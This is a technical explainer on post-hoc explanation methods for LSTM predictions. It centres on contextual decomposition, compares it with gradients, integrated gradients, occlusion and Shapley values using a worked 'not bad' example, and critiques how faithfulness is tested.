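# Explaining LSTM Predictions After Training: Contextual Decomposition, Infidelity Objectives and Tests of Faithfulness

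## How an LSTM makes a prediction and what it means to explain one

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time, such as a word or an hour's measurements. It carries a memory from each step to the next, so an early element can still affect the final output. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the design in 1997, and for years it was a standard part of systems for translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis (classifying a text as positive or negative). Transformers, which relate all positions of a text to one another at once, have since replaced it in most language work. But the design suits any ordered record, and researchers have also trained LSTMs and closely related recurrent networks on hospital visits, intensive-care charts, phone-sensor readings and payment histories.

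In several of these settings, a person has to act on the network's output, which is a probability without any reasons. Post-hoc methods try to supply the reasons by computing how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction, without changing the trained model. Many such methods exist, and they often disagree. To choose between them, we need some idea of what the network does with its inputs and what would count as a correct description of that.

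### The network, step by step

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) write the standard LSTM as six equations in *Beyond Word Importance*. At step $t$ the network receives an input vector $x_t$ (for text, a list of numbers representing a word) and two vectors from the previous step, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and the cell state $c_{t-1}$. Both states start at zero.

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$
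$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \quad \text{(forget gate)}$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \quad \text{(candidate)}$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \quad \text{(cell state)}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) \quad \text{(hidden state)}$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and $V$ and the constants $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The candidate $g_t$ is new content that the network could write into its memory, and the input gate sets the fraction that it does write. The forget gate sets the fraction of the old memory that the network keeps. The output gate controls how much of the updated memory appears in the hidden state, which the next step receives.

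After the last step $T$, a linear layer turns the hidden state $h_T$ into one score per class, $W h_T$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Many attribution methods explain a class score rather than its probability, because the score is linear in $h_T$ and can be split into a sum of contributions, while the softmax is nonlinear and does not preserve that sum.

### Why gates make inputs interact

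Each gate depends on the current input and all earlier ones. The network multiplies gates by content, so the inputs no longer contribute separately. Murdoch and colleagues built contextual decomposition on this observation. The method splits every LSTM state into a part due to a chosen phrase and a remainder.

A made-up network with a single unit shows the effect when it reads "not bad". The previous hidden state, $h_{t-1}$, is 0.5 if the previous word was "not" and 0 if there was no previous word. The input $x_t$ is $-1$ for "bad" and 0 if the word is absent. After training, the input gate depends only on the previous hidden state, $i_t = \sigma(2 - 8h_{t-1})$, and the candidate depends only on the current word, $g_t = \tanh(x_t)$. The forget gate is so close to zero that the old cell content drops out. The new cell state is then $i_t \times g_t$, and a negative value means negative sentiment.

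| Words present | Input gate | Candidate | Cell state |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" only | 0.881 | −0.762 | −0.671 |
| "not bad" | 0.119 | −0.762 | −0.091 |

"Not" contributes nothing by itself, but it closes the gate, so very little of "bad" gets through. The separate effects sum to −0.671, while the two words together give −0.091. The difference, +0.580, is the interaction, the part of a group's contribution left after subtracting the sum of its members' separate contributions.

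An attribution is a number assigned to an input, or to a group of inputs, for its contribution to one prediction. In this example, a defensible attribution for "not" is 0 if the word is considered alone, or +0.580 if it is considered next to "bad". Much of the disagreement between methods is about which input or group of inputs should receive that 0.580.

### Four standard methods

**Gradient times input** multiplies the input by the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes as the input changes. For a word vector $x_t$ and class score $f_c$, the attribution is the dot product $(\nabla_{x_t} f_c)^\top x_t$. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, note that it requires only one forward and one backward pass through the network. In a linear model without a constant, the products sum exactly to the output. In a nonlinear model,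 the gradient describes the function only near the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this can fail with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the only input receives zero attribution.

Their remedy, **integrated gradients**, collects slopes along the whole way. It starts from a baseline input $x'$ meant to represent absence, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and accumulates the gradient at every point:

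$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions then add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The drawback is that the user must choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero vector for text, but Murdoch and colleagues obtained reasonable values on LSTMs only after long experimentation and correspondence with the method's creators, and settled on a sequence of full stops.

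**Occlusion**, or leave-one-out, needs no gradients. It replaces one word vector with zeros, runs the network again and records the drop in the score, $f_c(x) - f_c(x_{|x_t = 0})$. Some versions use the drop in probability or log probability. A sequence of $T$ words takes $T$ extra runs, so the method requires a lot of computation for long records. The result is easy to interpret because it is the measured effect of removing the word.

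**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's joint winnings among its members. Put the inputs in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when input $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all orderings. For two inputs there are only two orderings, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes the result out:

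$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\{[v(1) - v(\varnothing)] + [v(1,2) - v(2)]\}$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. With the numbers above, "not" adds 0 to the output when it is included before "bad" and 0.580 when it is included after, so its value is the average, 0.290. Each word receives half of the interaction.

Here are the results of all four for the one-unit network, where absence is coded as zero and the hidden state of 0.5 represents "not". The true change from no words to both words is −0.091.

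| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.320 | −0.050 | +0.270 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.335 | −0.426 | −0.091 |
| Occlusion | +0.580 | −0.091 | +0.489 |
| Shapley values | +0.290 | −0.381 | −0.091 |

Occlusion's sum is too large because it counts the interaction twice, once for each word. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the correct total but still differ, so a correct total does not determine how to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example using the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero and inputs 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. They concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

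Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that among attributions that add up over inputs, only Shapley values meet three conditions: they match the model's output, give nothing to absent inputs, and never lower an input's score when a change to the model makes that input matter more. The proof takes $v(S)$ as given, but most models cannot run with inputs missing, so computing $v(S)$ requires choosing what to put in their place. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three usual choices: a fixed reference value, values drawn from the data at large, or values drawn from the data consistent with the inputs that remain.

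*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that these choices give such different results that the uniqueness proof loses its force. In one example, the model returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$. The data contain one rare row with $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, so knowing $x$ reveals $y$, and the version that respects the data credits each variable with 11.25. In an example with real data, a linear model of diabetes progression used 3 of 10 variables. The data-respecting version gave the other 7 non-zero scores, whereas the fixed-reference version gave them zero. *InstaSHAP* objects that fixed references overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistical structure of the data. But if the aim is to report what a particular network computed, the explanation should describe the algebra, and crediting an unused variable is an error.

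### Faithful and plausible explanations

Readers would probably like some of the four rows above better than others, but their preference isn't evidence of how the model reached its prediction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may then be worse than an obviously poor one.

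They therefore conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether the explanation was right would not need it. They also reject gains in people's performance as evidence of faithfulness. To show why, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false.

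Measurements also show that one explanation can agree with people better than another while reflecting less well what the model used. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. On five of them, they tested a classifier in which BERT, a transformer, feeds an LSTM. They compared the model's attention weights, which set how much each word counts in a summary of the text, with LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. On film reviews, attention agreed better with the human marks, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280, where random scores reached 0.259. But deleting the words LIME ranked highest changed the prediction by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention. Two other datasets showed the same reversal, and LIME did better on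 both measures on the remaining two. Agreement with people is therefore only sometimes a guide to what the model used, and a researcher cannot tell when from the agreement score alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, on which models and for which kinds of input, rather than whether it is faithful, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and some input will always expose the omission. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check must be capable of refuting the explanation to count as a test.

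The meaning of "the process" remains unsettled. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on every input receive identical attributions, even if their internal structures differ. On that view, an explanation can be faithful only to the function from inputs to outputs. A method that works through an LSTM's gates may give such networks different attributions, but its defenders can reply that the gates are exactly what they want to describe.

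### Testing by removal

If an explanation correctly identifies the inputs that influenced a prediction, removing them should change the model's output. DeYoung and colleagues base two measures on this idea. Let $m(x)$ be the probability the model gives its predicted class on the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the selected words.

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

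Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability after deleting the selected words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the selected words remain, and lower is better. If a review scores 0.90 in full, 0.55 without the selected words and 0.85 on those words alone, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05. For methods that rank words instead of selecting them, the benchmark averages the result over deletions of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent.

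But a review with its main words removed is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, so training did not constrain the model's response to it. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise argued that scrambling an image's important pixels may lower the score simply because the network was never given such an image before. They found no empirical test that could separate artefacts of the alteration from a misbehaving model or a bad attribution, so they turned to axioms. Shapley values have the same problem, since computing them requires running the model on many inputs with parts removed.

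*Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* found that occlusion also gave unreliable scores on LSTMs that had learned to subtract one number in a sequence from another. The paper suggests this was probably because every training sequence contained both numbers, so the networks had not learned to handle a sequence with only one.

This weakness can also be exploited deliberately. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a wrapper that detects whether the model is receiving a whole text or a cut one and adjusts the output accordingly. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.13 to 0.61, and that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. The F1 score on the task stayed at 58.2 in both cases. An ordinary LSTM would not be expected to contain such a wrapper, but the result shows that a worthless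 explanation can score highly.

A recent statement of the problem puts both difficulties into one definition. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful, with respect to a given family of interventions on the model and a given tolerance, if it meets two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the attribution scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within the tolerance.
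- *Validity*: training prepared the model for the altered states that the interventions produce.

No list with one number per word can meet the agreement condition for "not bad", because the two words interact. Deleting "not" changes the output by 0.580, deleting "bad" by −0.091, and deleting both by −0.091. Word scores that match the first two changes would predict a change of 0.489 for deleting both. The best list misses each of the three changes by 0.193, about twice the size of the output it is supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps over words assume independent contributions, an assumption they do not endorse. Adding a third number for the whole phrase removes the error, which is the practical reason to score phrases and interactions as well as words. The infidelity score averages the square of this kind of error, the difference between predicted and observed changes,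 over many perturbations.

Validity is harder to ensure after training. Madsen and colleagues use the definition to argue that post-hoc methods offer no guarantee. They work at Guide Labs, which has an interest in that conclusion because it trains language models with masked words from the start, so that a missing word is a familiar input. They accept that a post-hoc method can succeed on a given model and deny only that ordinary training ensures it. For an LSTM already in use at a hospital, one can measure agreement, but validity depends on whether the training data happened to contain gaps like those the test creates. Contextual decomposition avoids altering the input by splitting up the computation on the original, but it does not specify an intervention whose effect its scores should predict.

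## Film and restaurant reviews: splitting an LSTM's output by phrase

Contextual decomposition grew out of a method that scored single words. In *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, Murdoch and Szlam (2017) divided an LSTM's output among the words of a text and used the scores to turn trained networks into ranked lists of phrases. The scores were informative, but each one combined a word's own effect with other words' effects on the gates, and the method could not separate the two.

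### Cell decomposition: scores for single words

The class score depends on the last hidden state, $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$. The cell state starts at zero, so $\tanh(c_T)$ is the sum of all the changes in $\tanh(c)$ along the sequence. Murdoch and Szlam's first score, the cell difference, credits each change to the word that the network read at that step. With $w_k$ for the output weights of class $k$:

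$$w_k h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_k \big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1}))\big)$$

The cell difference goes wrong on the one-unit "not bad" network. To run the network from the first word, we set the input for "not" to 0.731, keep the output gate fully open at 1, and make the class score equal the hidden state. At the first step the input gate is 0.881 and the candidate is 0.624, so the cell state becomes 0.549 and the hidden state 0.500. At the second step the forget gate drops all the old content, and both states end at −0.091. The cell difference is then +0.500 for "not" and −0.591 for "bad". The +0.500 describes a change that the second step undid.

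Murdoch and Szlam found many false positives with this score, and they designed a second one to correct it. Unrolling the cell update gives one term per word, reduced by every forget gate that comes after it:

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{T} f_k\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

Cell decomposition adds these terms in reading order and credits each word with the change in $\tanh$ that its term produces. In the example it gives 0 to "not" and −0.091 to "bad", which removes the false positive. But "not" closed the input gate and so cancelled most of the effect of "bad", and its score doesn't reflect this. The cancellation instead reduces the size of the score for "bad", because $e_j$ contains an input gate partly set by earlier words and forget gates partly set by later words.

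To check the scores, Murdoch and Szlam used them to build a classifier. They looked for phrases, or runs of words, with high scores and ranked each by its average contribution to one class relative to the other, over all its occurrences. The classifier finds the highest-ranked phrase in a new text, returns that phrase's class and ignores the rest of the text. The ranked phrases are readable. Those from Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses include "hidden gem" and "not worth the money".

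| Percentage correct | Yelp | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Rules from cell difference | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The Treebank consists of sentences from film reviews, and WikiMovies is a set of questions about films to be answered from Wikipedia articles. Cell decomposition does best on two of the three datasets, Yelp and WikiMovies. The paper describes it as equal to or better than the cell difference on both sentiment datasets, although in the paper's own results it is 1.2 points behind on the Treebank. The advantage is larger on Yelp, where reviews average 160 words and the forget gates act over more steps.

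These figures measure accuracy against the correct answers. Murdoch and Szlam present the gap of under 6 points on WikiMovies as the rules' error in approximating the LSTM, but two classifiers with similar accuracy can be right on different questions. Measuring how often the rules and the LSTM gave the same answer would have been a more direct test.

The rules misclassified some reviews that the LSTM got right. One negative review read "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental", but the rules matched "gets the job done" and classified it as positive. Another review praised a film as a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess", but the rules matched "mess" and classified it as negative. In both cases the LSTM had learned something about how the phrase combines with the words around it, which a product of word scores cannot express.

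### Splitting the gates

Murdoch and colleagues begin by choosing a phrase, which can be any unbroken run of words $x_q, \dots, x_r$, down to a single word. Contextual decomposition (CD) then carries two running totals through the sequence for each state:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

Here $\beta$ is the part due to the phrase alone. The remainder, $\gamma$, contains the effects of the other words and all joint effects of the phrase and the other words. All totals start at zero. Scoring a different phrase requires another pass with new totals, but the states do not change.

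The difficulty is that the gates are nonlinear. The input gate applies $\sigma$ to a sum of four terms, and $\sigma$ of a sum is not the sum of the separate values of $\sigma$. The terms come from the current word ($W_i x_t$), the two parts of the previous hidden state ($V_i \beta_{t-1}$ and $V_i \gamma_{t-1}$) and the bias ($b_i$). CD therefore needs a rule for dividing the gate's value into one share per term:

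$$i_t = i_t^{x} + i_t^{\beta} + i_t^{\gamma} + i_t^{b}$$

Cell decomposition faced a similar problem with $\tanh$ and solved it by adding the terms in reading order. The four terms inside a gate have no natural order, so CD averages over orders, as Shapley values do. For two terms and $\tanh$, the first share is

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)] + [\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)]\}$$

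For example, $\tanh(2 - 1)$ is 0.762. If 2 is added first, it raises $\tanh$ from 0 to 0.964. If it is added after −1, it raises $\tanh$ from −0.762 to 0.762, a change of 1.523. Its share is the average of the two changes, about 1.244. The same calculation gives −1 a share of about −0.482, and the two shares add up to 0.762, as they should.

Because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, no unit could produce a value of 1.244. The shares are accounting quantities, not states of the network. Nor is a phrase's share quite literally "due to the phrase alone". If the 2 belonged to the phrase and the −1 to the remainder, the phrase by itself would produce 0.964. Its share is 29 per cent larger because the averaging includes an order in which the remainder came first.

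Murdoch and colleagues saw improvements when they used only orders in which the bias comes first, so that its share is fixed before any input is added. Because $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, a sigmoid's changes measured from zero add up to 0.5 less than the gate's value. The calculation below therefore gives the bias all of $\sigma(b)$, the value the gate would take with no input.

Murdoch and colleagues call their decomposition exact, which is right in the sense that its two parts always add up exactly to the network's state. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the method as a set of separate Shapley decompositions, one for each gating mechanism, and adds that it only approximates a word's impact on the predicted label. This is also right, because the amount assigned to each part depends on how the method divides each nonlinearity. Computing Shapley values inside the gates at every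 step does not give the phrase's Shapley value for the final output.

### Multiplying out the cell update

Once each gate is written as a sum, the products in the cell update expand into products of single terms. The new content $i_t \odot g_t$ expands into sixteen products because the input gate and the candidate each have four terms. When the current word is inside the phrase, CD assigns these products as follows.

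| Input gate term | × $W_g x_t$ | × $V_g \beta_{t-1}$ | × $b_g$ | × $V_g \gamma_{t-1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_i x_t$ | phrase | phrase | phrase | remainder |
| $V_i \beta_{t-1}$ | phrase | phrase | phrase | remainder |
| $b_i$ | phrase | phrase | remainder | remainder |
| $V_i \gamma_{t-1}$ | remainder | remainder | remainder | remainder |

Any product that involves $\gamma$ goes to the remainder, even if its other factor comes from the phrase, since it is an interaction with something outside the phrase. A product of a phrase term and a bias goes to the phrase. This is reasonable because the network would apply its biases to the phrase even if it read nothing else. The product of two biases goes to the remainder because it would be present without any words.

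The forget gate multiplies the old cell state. CD divides this gate into four shares in the same way and applies the same rule to the products:

$$\beta_t^f = (f_t^{x} + f_t^{\beta} + f_t^{b}) \odot \beta_{t-1}^c, \qquad \gamma_t^f = f_t \odot c_{t-1} - \beta_t^f$$

The remainder thus contains the part of the old $\gamma^c$ that the gate preserves, plus the effect of $\gamma$ on how much of the phrase's own content the gate preserves.

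If $\beta_t^u$ and $\gamma_t^u$ are the two parts of the new content in the table, the new cell totals are $\beta_t^c = \beta_t^f + \beta_t^u$ and $\gamma_t^c = \gamma_t^f + \gamma_t^u$.

When the current word lies outside the phrase, every product that contains $x_t$ goes to the remainder. So if a later word's input lowers the forget gate and the network drops information from the phrase, CD assigns that word's direct effect to $\gamma$ rather than counting it as a loss to the phrase. Anyone implementing this case should use the paper's main text, because one condition in the appendix's general formula reads $t > q, t < r$, which describes positions inside the phrase, while the surrounding explanation has $t < q$ or $t > r$.

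The last step of the update passes the cell state through $\tanh$ and the output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma_t^c)$$

CD does not split the output gate as it does the forget gate. Murdoch and colleagues report that splitting it did not improve results. The gate that scales the phrase's part therefore depends on all the words read so far, which is a second way for context to enter a score meant to exclude it. Murdoch and colleagues do not say how they measured improvement, either for this choice or for the choice about biases. If they measured agreement with expected sentiment, the design already favours scores that look sensible to a reader.

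After the final word, the class probabilities are $\text{SoftMax}(W\beta_T + W\gamma_T)$, where $W\beta_T$ contains the phrase's score for each class. Murdoch and colleagues interpret these scores like coefficients in logistic regression, a linear model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. With two classes, a phrase whose scores differ by 0.69 doubles the odds of the higher-scoring class if the remainder, $W\gamma_T$, stays the same.

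### "Not bad", step by step

We first take "bad" as the chosen phrase. At the first step the network reads "not", which lies outside the phrase, so the hidden state of 0.500 belongs entirely to $\gamma$. At the second step the input gate is $\sigma(2 - 8 \times 0.5) = 0.119$. The bias is counted first, so its share is $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. Adding the term from "not" lowers the gate to 0.119, so the share of "not" is −0.762. The candidate is $\tanh(-1)$, also −0.762, and comes entirely from "bad".

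Two of the sixteen products are different from zero:

- the bias times "bad", $0.881 \times (-0.762) = -0.671$, which goes to the phrase
- the gate share from "not" times "bad", $(-0.762) \times (-0.762) = +0.580$, which goes to the remainder

The cell state of −0.091 is therefore split into −0.671 for "bad" and +0.580 for everything else. The split separates the word from the gate that "not" closed on it, which cell decomposition could not do. The final $\tanh$ needs one more averaging, and the score for "bad" comes out as

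$$\tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh(-0.671) + [\tanh(-0.091) - \tanh(0.580)]\} = -0.599$$

If the phrase is "not bad", both products belong to $\beta$. If it is "not" alone, both belong to $\gamma$, because each contains the input "bad". The last column of the table gives the hidden state when the network reads only the phrase, with zero in place of each word outside it.

| Phrase | $\beta^c$ | $\gamma^c$ | CD score | Network run on the phrase alone |
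|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | −0.091 | 0 | 0 |
| "bad" | −0.671 | +0.580 | −0.599 | −0.586 |
| "not bad" | −0.091 | 0 | −0.091 | −0.091 |

The interaction is the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts: $-0.091 - 0 - (-0.599) = +0.509$, calculated from the unrounded scores. The same subtraction in the last column gives +0.495, so CD has recovered the negation from a single input and estimated its size almost correctly. The small discrepancy comes from the averaging in the final $\tanh$. It would grow with inputs that push the units closer to their limits, as in the example with 2 and −1.

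The table also suggests which intervention CD's scores predict, a question its definition leaves open. In this network, the scores are close to the result of running the phrase by itself, but they poorly predict the effect of deleting it. Removing "bad" from "not bad" changes the hidden state by only 0.091, so treating the word's score of −0.599 as the effect of removal would overestimate its size more than sixfold.

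The method is slower than computing a gradient. Arras and colleagues count one forward pass per word to score all the words of a text. Scoring phrases as well adds many more passes, since a 40-word review contains 820 runs of one or more consecutive words.

### The 2018 tests on reviews

Murdoch and colleagues trained one LSTM on the two-class version of the Treebank and another on Yelp reviews. The Treebank has human sentiment labels for both whole sentences and the phrases inside them, so it can be searched for sentences whose phrases differ in sentiment. The Treebank LSTM had 168 hidden units and classified 87.2% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 83.2% for a logistic regression that ignored word order. The Yelp LSTM, trained on 560,000 reviews, had an error of 4.6%, compared with 5.7% for a logistic regression on short word sequences. To save computation, they reported interpretation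 results for Yelp only on a random sample of reviews with at most 40 words, a quarter of the average length.

They compared CD with cell decomposition, integrated gradients, leave-one-out and gradient times input. In the table, word correlation is the correlation between each method's word scores and the logistic regression coefficients, and phrase separation measures how well a method distinguishes positive from negative phrases inside sentences of the opposite sentiment.

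| Method | Word correlation, Treebank | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

On single words, CD is the best method on the Treebank by a small margin, but its forerunner beats it on Yelp. Murdoch and colleagues claim only that CD compares favourably here, and their main interest is in phrases.

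Murdoch and colleagues' leading example from Yelp is "used to be my favorite". The phrase is negative, but "favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a logistic regression coefficient in the 93rd percentile. Contextual decomposition (CD) scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or highly negative. To see whether this held more generally, they searched Yelp for phrases of up to five words that had strong sentiment and contained a shorter phrase with strong sentiment of the opposite kind. They used a logistic regression to identify the strong phrases. CD gave clearly different scores to the positive and negative inner phrases, while every other method gave the two groups scores that overlapped almost completely.

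Their claim that the other methods cannot recognise such phrases is too harsh, at least for leave-one-out. In the one-unit network, "bad" scores −0.091 under occlusion and −0.599 under CD. Both scores are correct, because occlusion measures the word's small effect after "not" and CD measures its large effect alone. Likewise, a neutral score for "favorite" may accurately reflect how little the LSTM's output would change if the word were removed from that sentence. The experiment shows that CD measures the effect of the word alone, but the other methods score poorly in it because they measure something else.

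If the word alone is what matters, an obvious alternative to CD is to run the LSTM on just the phrase, but the 2018 comparison omits it. Murdoch's 2019 dissertation, *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, makes a related comparison for a later version of CD on an image classifier. The activations that CD assigned to one patch were similar in the early layers to those from blanking out the rest of the image, but differed in the later layers. For LSTMs on text, the 2018 tests don't show how much CD adds over running the model on the phrase alone, which is much simpler.

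The separation scores come from longer phrases. Murdoch and colleagues searched the Treebank for sentences containing a phrase that had the opposite label to the whole sentence and made up one to two thirds of its length. One such review, labelled negative, opens with praise for the actress Robin Tunney and then criticizes her choice of films. Only CD scored the first half as positive. Across all the cases, integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases, and cell decomposition tended to score negative phrases above positive ones.

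They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It compares the share of positive phrases that score above a cut-off with the share of negative phrases that do, and takes the largest gap over all possible cut-offs. A value of 1 means that some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. CD scored 0.74, well above the 0.61 for gradients. However, three of the methods were at a disadvantage because they only produce word scores, which the experimenters had to add up to score a phrase.

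Murdoch and colleagues point out that gradients and leave-one-out, CD's nearest competitors on this test, had been weak on single words, and they take this as strong evidence that CD is superior. But the changes in ranking also cast doubt on the tests. Gradient times input comes last on words and second on phrases, while integrated gradients falls from second to fourth. If both tests measured how faithfully a method describes the same LSTM, their rankings would probably agree more.

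The negation test is closest to CD's purpose. The experimenters used a list of eleven negating words, such as "not", "lacks" and "never", to find phrases of fewer than ten words in which a negation precedes something positive or negative. As in the example above, they computed the interaction by subtracting the scores of the negation and the negated part from the score of the whole phrase. Phrases like "isn't a bad film" should have positive interactions, and phrases like "isn't very interesting" should have negative ones.

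CD clearly separated the scores of the two groups, which lay towards the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions in short phrases. Leave-one-out, the only other method that could produce interaction scores, gave many phrases in both groups scores near zero. This fits the arithmetic of CD, which keeps the product of gate and content that carries a negation. Murdoch and colleagues conclude that their LSTM had learned a mechanism for negation.

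They also used $\beta_T$ itself, before the output weights reduce it to a score, as a vector representing each phrase. The nearest neighbours of the interaction in "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", but also "without sham". They describe this evidence as anecdotal.

### Is logistic regression a fair reference?

Arras and colleagues reject the comparison with logistic regression. A linear model over words ignores word order and context, which the LSTM can use, so they think agreement with the linear model does not adequately test an explanation of the LSTM. They extend the objection more cautiously to the phrase tests, since a score or human label for a phrase on its own also leaves out the rest of the sentence.

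An explainer could beat CD on either measure without looking at the LSTM. Returning the logistic regression's own coefficients would give a word correlation of 1, and looking up the Treebank's label for each phrase would give a separation of 1. Comparing explanations with human labels tests what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A good result may mean that the LSTM judges phrases as people do and that CD reports this correctly, but the test does not isolate whether CD's report is correct.

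Nobody knows how closely a faithful explanation of the LSTM should match the logistic regression's coefficients. The match should not be perfect, because the LSTM was 4 points more accurate on the Treebank and so must have handled at least some sentences differently. The correlation of 0.758 on the Treebank means that the coefficients account for about 57 per cent of the variation in CD's word scores, and on Yelp the figure is 27 per cent. The rest could be a real difference between the two models or an error in CD. For the same reason, CD's lead over integrated gradients on the Treebank, 0.758 against 0.724, is too small to rank the two methods by faithfulness.

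Still, the comparison is a reasonable check that CD is not broken. On Yelp the two models had errors of 5.7% and 4.6%, so both must have been correct on at least 89.7% of the test reviews. They may have reached the same answers for different reasons, but with sentiment it would be surprising if they relied on entirely different words. Logistic regression is also independent of CD's algebra, so a correlation of 0.758 would be hard to explain if the derivation contained a serious mistake or the averaging produced mostly noise. A reference without context suits CD because CD is meant to remove context, although this also makes the comparison unfair to leave-one-out. The experiment is not enough to show that CD describes the network better than its rivals do.

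Arras and colleagues mention an easy sanity check, which is to randomise the model's weights and confirm that the explanations change. The two imaginary explainers would fail it, because the coefficients and human labels they use would stay the same. The 2018 experiments did not include this check. Murdoch concedes in his dissertation that validation was a recurring challenge and that each new method needed its own evaluation scheme.

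Arras and colleagues themselves provided better evidence for CD in 2019, when they tested it on the Treebank by removing words. Their LSTM read each sentence in both directions and sorted it into five classes. They took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words, deleted up to three words from each in order of each method's scores, and measured the change in accuracy. They scaled the results so that random deletion scored 0 and occlusion by change in probability scored 100. Occlusion serves as a practical ceiling because it chooses words by nearly the same operation as the test.

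When the experimenters deleted the words that CD ranked highest from correctly classified sentences, CD scored 92, against 66 for gradient times input. For misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest scores for the true class, to test whether this would correct the prediction. CD scored only 36 on this test, against 31 for gradient times input. So CD finds the words that support a correct prediction almost as well as occlusion does, but is much less successful at finding the words that cause errors.

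This test needs no linear model or phrase labels, and deleting one to three words changes a film review only mildly. However, it tests only single words, not the interactions that CD was built to capture. In the same study, both CD and occlusion gave unreliable scores on the LSTMs that had learned subtraction. Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates in those LSTMs were saturated, with values so close to their limits that the averaged shares no longer described them well.

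## Adding, subtracting and planted words: tests with a known answer

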